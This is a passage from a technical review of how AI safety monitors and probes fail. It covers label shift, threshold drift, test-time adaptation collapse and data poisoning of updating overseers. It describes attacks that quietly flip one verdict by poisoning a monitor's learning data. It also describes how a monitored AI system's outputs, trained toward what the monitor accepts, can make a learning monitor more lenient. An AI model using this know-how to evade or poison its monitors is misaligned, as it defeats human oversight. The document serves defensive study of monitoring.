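Canavan and colleagues needed the correct labels to discover that the methods had failed. A developer who uses such a method on a task that people cannot judge has no such labels, and every other sign can look normal even when the method has failed. A CCS probe's loss can be as low when the probe has learned Alice's opinion as when it has learned the truth. A high coherence score may mean that all the labels reflect the same misconception. Agreement between two methods is also weak evidence, since CCS and PCA often learn the same distraction.

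Testing on a similar task with known answers gives some information, but these tasks tend to be convenient ones on which the methods already do well. The easy-to-hard probe was a fairly good detector on one Llama model and a poor one on the other, and without labeled commands a developer could not have known whether it worked on their model. Canavan and colleagues warn that an overseer meant to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice might seem to work until it failed catastrophically.

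Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues suggest a check that needs no correct labels. A developer can add a cue at random, such as an expert's opinion, and see whether the verdicts follow it. Because the cue is random, any connection between it and the verdicts is a fault. The check can reveal such faults, but passing it proves little because it covers only the distractions that somebody thought to try.

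### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tested two ways to make the methods more robust. The first combines many probes, in the hope that some have found the truth. They took 128 or 256 probes, either random or from PCA, and added them one at a time. A probe counted positively if it agreed with the existing group on more than half of the examples, and negatively otherwise. The weakness is that a majority can form around a distraction.

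The second remedy combines unlabeled data with easy labeled data. One version trains a single probe to minimize the CCS loss on the hard examples and to answer the easy ones correctly. The unlabeled data should show which features are prominent in the hard task, and the easy labels should rule out those unrelated to truth. Another version uses the easy labels to weight each probe in a group.

Both remedies helped in some tests, but neither helped reliably. Only groups of PCA probes followed the facts rather than political leaning, and they did not solve the similar problem with toxic comments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier remedy that groups similar pairs and normalizes each group separately, which should remove whatever distinguishes the groups. When Canavan and colleagues applied it to the math problems with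 the professor's opinion, accuracy did not noticeably improve.

### A few well-chosen labels

Later work has made more progress by adding labels. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts. Some earlier probes seemed to detect how likely an answer was, or whether it followed the instructions, rather than whether it was true. The researchers then trained a new probe on examples in which truth did not coincide with these other features, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98. This is a supervised answer to the objection of Farquhar and colleagues. Labels can separate truth from another feature only if developers know about that feature and can construct examples in which the two differ.

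In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten bad examples, with either an equal number of good examples or many more. For the best probes, using 1,750 good emails instead of a handful raised the AUROC for detecting spam by 0.045 on average. On a test of dishonest answers, using 340 good examples raised it by 0.055. A large surplus of good examples weakened the unsupervised probes, but it helps a probe that has labels for both good and bad examples.

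This suggests that a developer with a few confirmed bad cases could use deployment data more simply, by labeling a random sample of interactions "good" without reading it. If one interaction in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 1,750 contains no bad ones about five times in six, so the labels would rarely be wrong unless someone had planted bad cases in the traffic. Tyagi and Heimersheim used good examples that already had labels, so their experiments do not test this directly. The benefit also may not carry over to new kinds of data. When they tested the email probes on text messages, the extra good examples slightly reduced the share of spam caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

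## Classifiers that adapt to a new setting

A monitor catches 90% of bad interactions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. One day it flags 5.45% of all traffic. If its error rates are still what they were in testing, developers can work out the base rate without reading a single interaction, by solving the earlier identity $q = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$ for $\theta$:

$$\theta = \frac{q-f}{r-f} = \frac{0.0545-0.01}{0.90-0.01} = 0.05$$

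So 5% of the interactions are bad.

Now suppose the true base rate is 1%, and many nurses start using the product to ask about drug doses. Their questions are harmless, but the monitor flags 41% of them. If nurses account for a tenth of the good traffic, the overall FPR rises from 1% to 5%. The monitor then flags 0.90 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.85% of interactions, and the formula gives a base rate of about 5.4%. The nurses' harmless questions caused the whole increase, but developers would think misuse had grown fivefold.

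The same 5.85% could also result from users moving toward topics that the monitor tends to flag. At a base rate of 1%, about 48% of the interactions this monitor flags are bad. If that share has stayed the same, the base rate is now 2.9%.

| What changed | Base rate if 5.85% of traffic is flagged |
|---|---|
| Only the number of bad interactions | 5.4% |
| The mix of topics, with flags as reliable as before | 2.9% |
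| New harmless traffic that the monitor mistakes for bad | 1.0% |

Nobody in this example is trying to fool the monitor.

### When the formula works

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. Lipton, Wang and Smola extended the idea to any number of classes in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). Their method works even with a biased or inaccurate classifier. With two classes, the TPR only has to differ from the FPR. But the method assumes pure label shift, meaning that the classes become more or less common but each looks as it did before. That is reasonable for a disease that becomes more common in winter but has the same symptoms. The assumption fails for the nurses because good interactions no longer look as they did.

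Pinterest's measurement system uses the formula with TPR and FPR estimates from freshly labeled samples. Dobi and colleagues draw these samples the same way as those for the daily measurement, and apply the correction once the AI labeler's FPR exceeds about a tenth of the measured violation rate.

The correction can also greatly underestimate the base rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked the work of customer transaction agents. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With $q = 0$, the formula gives a base rate of zero or less, whatever error rates developers enter.

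Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data without assuming something about how the data changed. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the old labeled data and the new inputs. In one of their examples, the same new inputs fit both covariate shift and label shift, but the classifier's error rate differs between the two.

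Developers can still estimate a classifier's error rate in a new setting. If it is wrong on 8% of the old cases, they find the confidence level that 8% of those cases fall below. If 15% of the new cases fall below that level, they estimate an error rate of 15%. Across several benchmarks, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. It would not help with a monitor that is confidently wrong about nurses, because the monitor's confidence would stay high.

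### The term that needs labels

Developers could also try to bound the damage instead of estimating it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a spam filter that learned from one group's email and now serves a new user. For every classifier $h$ in a chosen family $H$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H}(U_S,U_T) + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

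The left side is the classifier's error in the new setting, the target. The right side has four terms:

- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is its error in the old setting, the source, which developers can measure with the labels they have.
- $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how different the two settings look to this family of classifiers. Take two classifiers from the family and compare how often they disagree on the old inputs $U_S$ and on the new inputs $U_T$. The divergence is twice the largest such difference that any pair produces. It requires no labels.
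- The square root allows for sampling error. It shrinks as the number of unlabeled cases from each setting, $m'$, grows, and increases with the complexity $d$ of the family.
- $\lambda$ is the combined error, on old and new data together, of the single classifier that does best on both.

Unlabeled data cannot reveal $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ includes errors on the new data, and counting those requires labels. For the spam filter, $\lambda$ is small if the new user agrees with the others about what spam is. If she considers the newsletters that everyone else wants to be spam, $\lambda$ is large no matter how similar her email looks to theirs. An overseer faces the same problem if a question about lethal doses is acceptable on a hospital's system but not on a public chatbot, because a classifier that reads only the question cannot be right in both places.

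The bound is also too loose to certify an overseer. With a simple family of classifiers ($d = 10$), 100,000 unlabeled cases from each setting and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is about 0.2. By comparison, a monitor that never flags anything has an error of only 0.0001 when one interaction in 10,000 is bad. The bound is more useful as a list of the quantities that have to be small.

Ben-David and Blitzer's team studied the remedy of collecting some labels in the new setting. They minimize a weighted sum of the errors on new and old labels. In their experiments on classifying sentiment, a well-chosen weight worked better than using either set alone or counting every label equally.

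### Two worlds with the same data

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, in general, no algorithm can avoid these terms by studying the new inputs more closely. Without labels from the new setting, an algorithm has a guarantee only if the divergence and $\lambda$ are both small. Assuming covariate shift does not remove the need for either condition.

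The proof compares two worlds in which none of the nurses' questions appeared in the old data. In one world all of these questions are acceptable, and in the other all of them are bad. The old labels and the new unlabeled questions are identical in both worlds, so a learner produces the same classifier in both. Its error rates on the new questions in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. More unlabeled questions would not change this. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no question changes its label within either world.

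The same work examines reweighting, in which developers train on the old labeled cases but give more weight to those that resemble the new traffic. It describes two tasks that look identical to the learner. In one, reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost zero, and in the other it raises the error from zero to almost 100%. The weights are also hard to estimate.

### WILDS 2.0

These are worst cases, and real shifts might be easier to handle. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, using eight datasets with realistic changes of setting. The tasks included identifying animals in photos from new wildlife cameras, finding tumors in tissue slides from a new hospital, and detecting toxic comments that mention different demographic groups. They added 14.5 million unlabeled examples, where possible from the same new setting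 as the test.

They compared ordinary training on the labeled data with seven methods that also used the unlabeled data:

- CORAL and DANN train the network to compute similar activations for old and new data, which should reduce the divergence.
- Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student are forms of self-training. FixMatch and Noisy Student also train the model to give the same answer when an image is altered.
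- SwAV and masked language modeling first train the model on a task that needs no labels, such as guessing missing words, and then on the labeled data.

Not every method suits every dataset, which leaves 35 comparisons with ordinary training. In 30 of them, the method that used unlabeled data scored lower in the new setting. Many of these differences are within the variation between runs, but some are large. For example, Pseudo-Label reduced accuracy on the tumor slides from 82.0% to 67.7%.

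Four of the five improvements came from Noisy Student and SwAV, on the tumor slides and satellite images. SwAV raised accuracy on the tumor slides to 91.4%. The fifth improvement was a gain of 0.3 points on toxic comments, where the standard deviation across runs was 2.6 points.

The toxicity task is the closest to an overseer's job. On the demographic group where each classifier did worst, accuracy was 66.6% with ordinary training, 66.9% with self-training and 65.7% with masked language modeling. It rose to 69.4% when the researchers supplied labels for the extra comments. Labels made a much larger difference on the satellite images, where accuracy in the worst region was 37.8% for the best method without the extra labels and 58.7% for training with them. The extra data contained much useful information, but the methods could not extract most of it without labels.

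Poor implementation is an unlikely explanation, because all the methods except CORAL beat ordinary training on a standard test that moves from photographs to sketches. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned every method on labeled data from another shifted setting, which a developer might not have. They point out that the successful methods depend heavily on altering images, for example by changing the colors, and that no equally good technique existed for text. Noisy Student may have done better than FixMatch because it updates its labels much less often. The language models in these tests are now old, so the text results are weak evidence of how a current overseer would do.

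### Tent adapts while the model is in use

The WILDS methods train a model before anyone uses it in the new setting. Tent, a method that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Tent*, adapts an image classifier during use and does not need the old data. It works in five steps:

1. A batch of images arrives, for example 64 of them. At each normalization layer, Tent computes the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of every signal in this batch, ignoring the values stored in training, and rescales the signal to $\bar x = (x-\mu)/\sigma$.
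2. The layer multiplies the result by a scale $\gamma$ and adds a shift $\beta$, and the network goes on to compute a probability $p_c$ for each class.
3. Tent calculates the entropy of each prediction, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is high when the classifier is undecided. With two classes, a prediction of 50/50 has an entropy of 0.69 and one of 90/10 has 0.33.
4. It changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy. They make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed.
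5. The next batch passes through the changed network.

Wang and colleagues show that a classifier's confident predictions on corrupted images are more often correct, so their method, Tent, trains the classifier to be more confident.

On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs degraded by 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the normalization statistics without the entropy step. On a set of smaller images, the error rate was 40.8% with no adaptation, 17.3% with recomputed statistics and 14.3% with Tent, so most of that gain came from recomputing the statistics.

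Tent makes a classifier's predictions more confident, which does not help when most of them are wrong. In one harder change of setting, a classifier trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, and Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### Collapse over long streams

Researchers usually tested Tent on one corruption at a time and restarted it from the original model for each. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) instead created streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually turns into another. On the easiest streams, the classifier was right 34.1% of the time without adaptation and 3.9% with Tent. All but one of the earlier adaptation methods they tested eventually did worse than no adaptation. The exception, EATA, also did worse on another type of network, where the classifier was right 38.5% of the time with EATA and 42.0%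 without adaptation.

Recomputing the normalization statistics for each batch, without any training, gave 42.6% accuracy on the easiest streams. This method carries nothing between batches, so errors cannot accumulate. Press and colleagues got the best results by resetting an adapting model to its original state every 1,000 batches, which gave 49.3%.

The length of the test mattered a great deal. A method called ETA looked stable on an earlier benchmark a tenth as long, but on the long streams of medium difficulty its accuracy fell to 1.1%, compared with 17.3% without adaptation. A monitor that handles 100,000 interactions a day would process as many inputs as the short test in about a week, and as many as the long one in two and a half months.

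The composition of each batch matters too. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) identified three conditions that earlier successes may have relied on: the data had a single type of shift, arrived in batches rather than one case at a time, and contained equal numbers of each class. Unequal numbers bias the normalization statistics toward the common classes. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), a follow-up, lists the same three conditions.

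An overseer can't meet the condition of equal numbers of acceptable and bad interactions. If one interaction in 10,000 is bad, more than 99% of batches of 64 contain no bad interactions. The overseer can also reach the lowest possible entropy by calling everything acceptable with complete confidence. It would then be right 99.99% of the time, and its developers would see no flags, just as they would in a week with no bad interactions.

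*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) explains why a model's collapse is hard to notice. A collapsed model puts nearly everything into a few classes, but without labels nobody can distinguish this from correct predictions on skewed data. The paper's proposed method resets part of the model whenever predictions become too lopsided, and even unnecessary resets helped. The method would not suit an overseer, whose correct predictions are always lopsided. The overseer would reset constantly and so stay close to the version its developers released.

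Recent work on images has continued to raise average accuracy, but adaptation can still fail. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when it detects drift, and gained two to three points over resetting on a fixed schedule. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that several newer methods also deteriorate over long streams, and that accuracy drops sharply after each scheduled reset. In one set of tests in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), Tent averaged 24.1% and a newer method, ReCAP, averaged 46.9%. The paper's own method still needs a detector for collapse. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) concludes that adapting normalization layers suits corrupted images, but that no approach is best for every kind of shift.

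### Adapting language models

Entropy is a less natural target for a model that writes text than for one that chooses among fixed classes. *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (2026) cites work that lowers perplexity instead, by training the model to assign higher probability to the incoming text. It also describes SLOT, which adapts the model to one prompt, has it answer and then resets it. An overseer that used SLOT would be inductive in practice, because one user's prompt could not affect the verdict on another's.

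Another method, TTRL, rewards a model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts agree on. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that TTRL typically goes through the test questions several times before giving its final answers, whereas real requests arrive one by one.

None of these objectives contains information about what is acceptable. Lowering perplexity on the nurses' questions might help an overseer interpret their abbreviations, which could well reduce its mistakes, but the overseer would not learn from this whether to allow the questions. Rewarding the majority answer would reinforce the verdict the overseer already tends to give.

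An experiment with models that answer questions about images gives probes a better prospect than the models they read. Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, corrupted the images and then shifted and rescaled the models' activations so that their mean and spread matched those for clean images:

$$T(x) = \mu_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{corrupted}}}\,(x-\mu_{\text{corrupted}})$$

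The better version of this correction recovered only 9% to 15% of the accuracy that three models had lost. But matching the statistics restored most of the accuracy lost by a linear probe that reads one combined set of activations per image. Corruption moves the activations for each patch of an image in a different direction, so no single correction fits them all. Combining the patches removes most of these differences and leaves a common shift that one correction can undo. A change in what users ask about may not be as simple as added noise.

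### Probes that rank well and flag too much

Safety probes have trouble with new kinds of traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that they struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. *False Sense of Security* (2025) argues that probes for malicious prompts learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness. When asked directly, the language models themselves correctly classified at least 96% of the prompts in each of four standard datasets.

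In the most recent tests, much of the error arises because the threshold no longer fits the new setting. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set the threshold of a jailbreak detector called MTK to flag 5% of benign prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. At the same threshold, MTK flagged 12% to 27% of benign prompts from real users, depending on the language model.

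This is the nurses' example with real data. On Llama 2, the detector caught 96.5% of jailbreaks on average and flagged 23.6% of the real users' benign prompts. A developer who still believed the FPR was 5% would conclude from the formula that about a fifth of the traffic was jailbreaks, although there were none.

Tehabsim and colleagues reduced the false alarms by using about 1,000 benign prompts from real users to set the threshold. But at this stricter threshold, the detectors missed most jailbreaks in some families, in some cases despite a high AUROC.

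The model can also change while the traffic stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold for an FPR of 1%, then replaced the underlying language model with an updated version while keeping the probes and thresholds fixed. Across 18 tests, the FPR at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The update moved the scores of good and bad prompts together and left their order almost intact, so the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and a developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed the change in FPR.

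Shire and Kim's repair was to run stored benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold. In the nine tests where they report the result, the average FPR returned to within 4% of its target. The prompts are trusted data, so this repair needs no new labels or deployment data. A more elaborate repair, which mapped the new model's activations back onto the old ones, preserved the AUROC but often left the FPR far from its target.

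Developers could also set the threshold on live traffic without labels, because bad interactions are rare. If one interaction in 10,000 is bad, a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic has an FPR between 0.99% and 1%. However, this method has the same weakness as flagging a fixed number of cases each day, and Shire and Kim warn that a changing base rate can distort repairs that use live traffic. Their stored prompts avoid this problem but can correct only for a change in the model. If nurses began using the product, the stored prompts would not include their questions.

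## What tampered data does to a classifier that keeps updating

The nurses distorted the monitor's statistics by accident, but an attacker can do so deliberately by poisoning the data. A classifier that updates during use is especially exposed because anyone who can use the product can add to the data it learns from, even without access to the developers' training data.

Three studies measured the damage to image classifiers. They reached different conclusions about how serious it is, largely because they made different assumptions about what the attacker knows and about the contamination share, the fraction of the learning data that the attacker controls.

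### Changing the verdict on someone else's image

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, gave the attacker the most knowledge. Their attacker can read the model's current parameters and all the other images in a batch of 200, as a malicious insider might. The attacker adds a few images to the batch to make the classifier give a particular wrong label to another user's image, without altering that image.

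This is possible because the tested adaptation methods recompute the normalization statistics on each batch. Suppose a batch contains 190 ordinary images, over which a signal averages 0, and 10 hostile images, each with a value of 20. The batch mean becomes 1, and the network subtracts 1 from that signal for every image.

On ImageNet-C, the degraded photographs used to test Tent, attacks with 5 hostile images (2.5% of the batch) succeeded in 58% to 81% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. Attacks with 10 succeeded in about 93% or more, and attacks with 20 succeeded every time. CIFAR-10-C, which has smaller images and only ten classes, was harder to attack. Attacks with 10 hostile images succeeded about a quarter of the time, and it took 40, or 20% of the batch, to reach 83% to 93%.

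The attacker can also try to make the classifier less accurate for everyone. On ImageNet-C, 20 hostile images raised Tent's error rate on the other images from 45% to 75%. But someone attacking an overseer would probably prefer to change one verdict, since a monitor that suddenly fails everywhere attracts attention. Wu and colleagues tested an attack designed to change one verdict without affecting the others. With 40 hostile images on CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded more than 75% of the time, while accuracy on the other images fell by only about two points.

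Two defences helped on ImageNet-C. The first was to start from a classifier trained on deliberately altered images. This cut the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points with 8 hostile images, but attacks with 32 still succeeded more than 70% of the time. The second was to blend the batch's statistics with those stored in training. When both defences were used, with a 60% weight on the stored statistics, attacks with 20 hostile images succeeded only about 20% of the time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more images could still often succeed.

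Adapting to each case separately removes this weakness. Wu and colleagues did not test such methods, both for this reason and because they usually perform worse. Language models generally normalize each case separately too, so one user's inputs cannot affect another's results through the normalization layers. An overseer built on a language model is still vulnerable if it scores a whole batch jointly, as EleutherAI's best detector did, or if it changes its own weights.

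### Lasting damage and repair

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who cannot see the model's parameters, its answers or other users' images. The attacker knows which adaptation method the model uses and has images similar to the model's training data, which is enough to build a stand-in model and use it to prepare hostile images.

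The damage varied widely among the four methods tested. One method, DUA, keeps a running average of the normalization statistics. Ten hostile images in a row reduced the accuracy of one classifier that used DUA from 76.2% to 41.8%. Tent degraded more slowly. After 40 batches of 200 hostile images each, its accuracy had fallen by 13 points on foggy images and 15 points on low-contrast images. When only a fifth of the stream was hostile, Tent lost between 3 and 12 points, depending on the type of image.

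Three defenses failed: compressing the images, reducing their color depth, and randomly resizing them. Training on hostile images in advance prevented the damage, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long.

Clean data largely repaired the damage. On blurred images, a classifier using DUA reached 66.6% accuracy after 50 hostile images followed by 500 clean ones, and 66.2% after 500 hostile images followed by 500 clean ones. Without adaptation, the same classifier reached 58.1%. A hundred clean images were not quite enough for a full recovery, even after only 20 hostile ones, and left accuracy at 64.5%.

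This happens because DUA stores its statistics as a running average, and in these tests its updates shrink until each new image contributes only 0.5%. After 500 clean images, about 8% of the average still comes from earlier images. When 100 clean images follow 20 hostile ones, nearly 40% still comes from before the clean images. Hostile images displace earlier clean ones in the same way, and accuracy was 44.4% after 500 clean images followed by 500 hostile ones.

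The clean images in these tests had the same blur as the images used to measure accuracy. Repair also requires the attacker to stop, and users receive wrong verdicts until it is complete. Cong and colleagues consider recovery inevitable after their attacks, but argue that a temporary failure is enough to cause a safety incident. The weekly jailbreak loop would recover less easily than DUA because it keeps its old data, so a false label from March would still be in the training set in June, and clean data could only dilute it.

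### A less powerful attacker with half the stream

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that both earlier studies may exaggerate the risk. They object that Wu and colleagues' attacker has access to too much information, and that Cong and colleagues' attacker delivers all the hostile images before ordinary traffic begins. The second objection is only partly fair, because Cong and colleagues also tested streams that mixed hostile and ordinary images.

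In Su and colleagues' setup, the attacker knows the model's starting weights, which is realistic if developers began with a public model. The attacker sends images alongside other users and sees the model's answers only to its own images. But the setup strongly favors the attacker in one respect, because half of the images in the stream are malicious by default.

Under these rules, the earlier attacks became much weaker. When half the stream was hostile, Su and colleagues' adapted version of Wu and colleagues' attack raised Tent's error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to 26.0%, and their version of Cong and colleagues' attack raised it to 33.8%. The stronger of two new attacks designed by Su and colleagues raised it to 73.9%. The table shows the error rate on other users' images under whichever new attack did more damage.

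| Contamination share | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 20% | 18% | 19% |
| 10% | 39% | 22% | 20% |
| 20% | 62% | 28% | 21% |
| 50% | 74% | 45% | 27% |

EATA and SAR are later methods that add safeguards to Tent's approach. Without adaptation, the error rate was about 44%, so even Tent did slightly better than a fixed classifier when a tenth of its stream was hostile. But these images are badly corrupted, so adaptation helps more than it usually would. An overseer that already works well on its traffic would gain less from adapting, and a much smaller share of contaminated data could make it worse than the fixed version.

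Hiding the current weights gave Tent little protection. The attacker could use the model's answers to keep a copy roughly up to date, and attacking with that copy worked as well as attacking with the real weights, producing error rates of 73.9% and 73.6% respectively. Hiding the weights helped EATA somewhat more, lowering the error rate from 52.3% to 45.2%.

Two other methods, CoTTA and ROID, held up well even when half the data stream was malicious. Their error rates on CIFAR-10-C rose from about 16% to at most 21%. CoTTA relies on a slowly changing average of the model's weights, and ROID keeps blending the updated weights with the original ones.

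Su and colleagues then added defences to simple entropy minimization, the principle behind Tent. Ignoring uncertain cases cut the error rate from 74% to 36% under one attack, but only from 54% to 46% under the other, because that attack uses cases on which the model is confident. They next required the model to give consistent answers on altered copies of each image, which lowered the error rates to 20% and 24%. Guiding the updates with a slow-moving average of the model reduced both to about 20%, roughly the rate with no attack.

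Su and colleagues conclude that these methods are more robust than earlier work suggested. That seems right for CoTTA and ROID, but Tent failed badly. Their results also concern average error, and a method with a stable average could still be wrong about the one kind of case an attacker targets. Wu and colleagues exploited this weakness in their attack. Su and colleagues did not test whether clean data would repair a damaged model.

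### An earlier case from network security

Security researchers encountered this problem long before test-time adaptation. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examines a detector of unusual traffic in the backbone networks that carry data between internet providers. The detector learns the main directions in which normal traffic varies and flags traffic that departs from them. Operators retrain such detectors periodically on recent traffic because traffic patterns change.

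Someone planning a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, can prepare by sending extra traffic while the detector is being trained. If the detector learns to treat that variation as normal, it may miss the real attack later. Rubinstein and colleagues evaluated three such schemes and found that moderate amounts of extra traffic made evasion substantially easier. The poisoning also upset the balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

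Keeping more directions of variation in the model did not protect it. The team instead developed a replacement based on robust statistics, which limit how much a few extreme cases can influence the model. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues later used the original detector in *Integrity Attack Case Study* (2019) as a textbook example of poisoning that makes a system miss attacks.

### How far an attacker can move a running mean

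Experiments can show that an attack works, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would fail. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) proved how far any attacker could get against one simple detector.

The detector stores the mean $c$ of recent cases and accepts a new case if it lies within a radius $r$ of that mean. Every accepted case $x$ shifts the mean by $(x-c)/n$, where $n$ is the effective number of cases in the mean. The attacker tries to move the mean toward a bad case that currently lies outside the radius, so that the detector will accept it.

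Let $D$ be the distance the mean has already moved. A hostile case has to lie within the radius to count, so it can increase $D$ by at most $r/n$. Honest cases average out at the original mean, so each one reduces $D$ by $D/n$ on average. If the contamination share is $\nu$, the expected change per case is at most

$$\frac{\nu r - (1-\nu)D}{n}$$

The two forces balance when

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r$$

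On average, a contamination share of 5% can move the mean by at most 0.053 of a radius, 20% by a quarter of a radius, and 50% by a full radius. Sending hostile cases for longer does not raise this limit. The limit also doesn't depend on the memory $n$, which only determines how quickly the mean approaches it. If the monitor's memory in the running example covers a week of traffic (700,000 cases), an attacker with a 5% share gets halfway to the limit in about five days.

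An earlier version of the work, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), applied the formula to real web traffic and 20 kinds of real attack on web servers. These attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 of a radius outside the accepted region. According to the formula, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic to get them accepted, and 10% would be enough for five of them. In a simulation of one attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, poisoning failed at 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

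If the attacker controls all the traffic, they can move the mean any distance, at a rate of one radius for every $n$ cases. Keeping all past cases slows the attacker greatly, because each new case counts for less than the one before. Moving the mean by three radii would then take at least 19 times the number of initial cases, instead of three times. But a detector that keeps every case also adapts slowly to legitimate changes, which were the reason for updating it.

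### When the detector starts rejecting honest cases

The limit depends mainly on the assumption that the detector keeps accepting honest cases, because only they pull the mean back. As the mean moves toward the attacker, honest cases on the far side fall outside the radius, so the detector rejects them and stops learning from them. The attacker then supplies a larger share of the cases it still learns from.

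Suppose the attacker sends 20% of the traffic and the detector accepts only half of the honest cases. The hostile share of accepted cases is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one-third, and the limit doubles from a quarter of a radius to half. The mean can actually move somewhat further, because the remaining honest cases are those nearest the attacker's side. Once it has moved by more than two radii, the detector may reject every honest case, leaving none to move the mean back.

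To prevent this, Kloft and Laskov put a cap on the false positive rate. If the detector begins to reject more than a share $\alpha$ of honest cases, operators restore a safe earlier version and switch off updating for a while. The limit then becomes

$$D \le \frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}\,r$$

With a contamination share of 5% and a cap of 0.5%, this is 0.058 of a radius, only slightly more than before. But operators have to measure the false positive rate on cases they know to be honest. An attacker can also trigger the cap deliberately to stop the detector from learning about a real change.

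The other assumptions are demanding too:

- The detector starts from clean data.
- Honest traffic does not drift. If users really change their behavior, the honest cases no longer pull the mean back to its original position.
- The radius stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov warn that a detector that also learned its radius would let attackers poison the radius.
- Hostile cases count only if the detector accepts them. Without this test, a single extreme case could move a mean as far as the attacker liked, which is why small shares did so much damage in Wu and colleagues' batches.

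The formula describes a mean in a fixed space of measurements. A neural network that updates its weights can change the measurements themselves, so this argument does not establish a comparable limit for it.

### Who writes the data

On a large public product, the contamination share $\nu$ can be tiny. If 1,000 of ten million equally active accounts are hostile, $\nu$ is 0.01% and the mean can move by only a ten-thousandth of a radius. An attacker would need an enormous number of accounts to do much damage to an overseer that weights every case equally.

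However, the effect depends on the hostile share of the data used for a particular update. If the overseer keeps separate statistics for each language, and the same 1,000 hostile accounts all write in a language with 5,000 users, the hostile share is 20%. Selecting cases for retraining can also raise the share. In the running example, 100 hostile cases are 0.1% of a day's traffic, but they are 10% of the retraining data if developers retrain only on the 1,000 most suspicious cases and all 100 are among them.

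A monitor that learns from the outputs of a single AI system is in a different position, because the system it judges produces nearly all of its training data. If those outputs are skewed in a way that moves the monitor, $\nu$ is close to 1 and the formula gives no useful limit. Adding users or copies of the model does not solve this, because the same model still writes the answers.

The skew can arise without any plan to deceive. If developers train the system in a way that rewards outputs the monitor accepts, its outputs will tend to cluster where the monitor is lenient. A monitor that learns to treat common outputs as normal would then become more lenient there. A fixed monitor can have the same blind spot, but it does not widen it by learning from the outputs it misses.

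### Defences for an overseer that updates

A fixed set of trusted cases can restore a limit even if the attacker writes the whole stream. Suppose a share $w$ of every update comes from trusted cases, which count no matter how far away they are. They pull the mean back in the way honest users did before, and the same calculation gives a maximum displacement of

$$D = \frac{1-w}{w}\,r$$

The trusted cases reduce the effect of legitimate changes as much as that of tampering. If every user's behavior shifts by some amount, the mean shifts by only $1-w$ times that amount.

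| Trusted share of each update | Most an attacker with the whole stream can move the mean | Share of an honest change followed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 radii | 90% |
| 50% | 1 radius | 50% |
| 90% | 0.11 of a radius | 10% |

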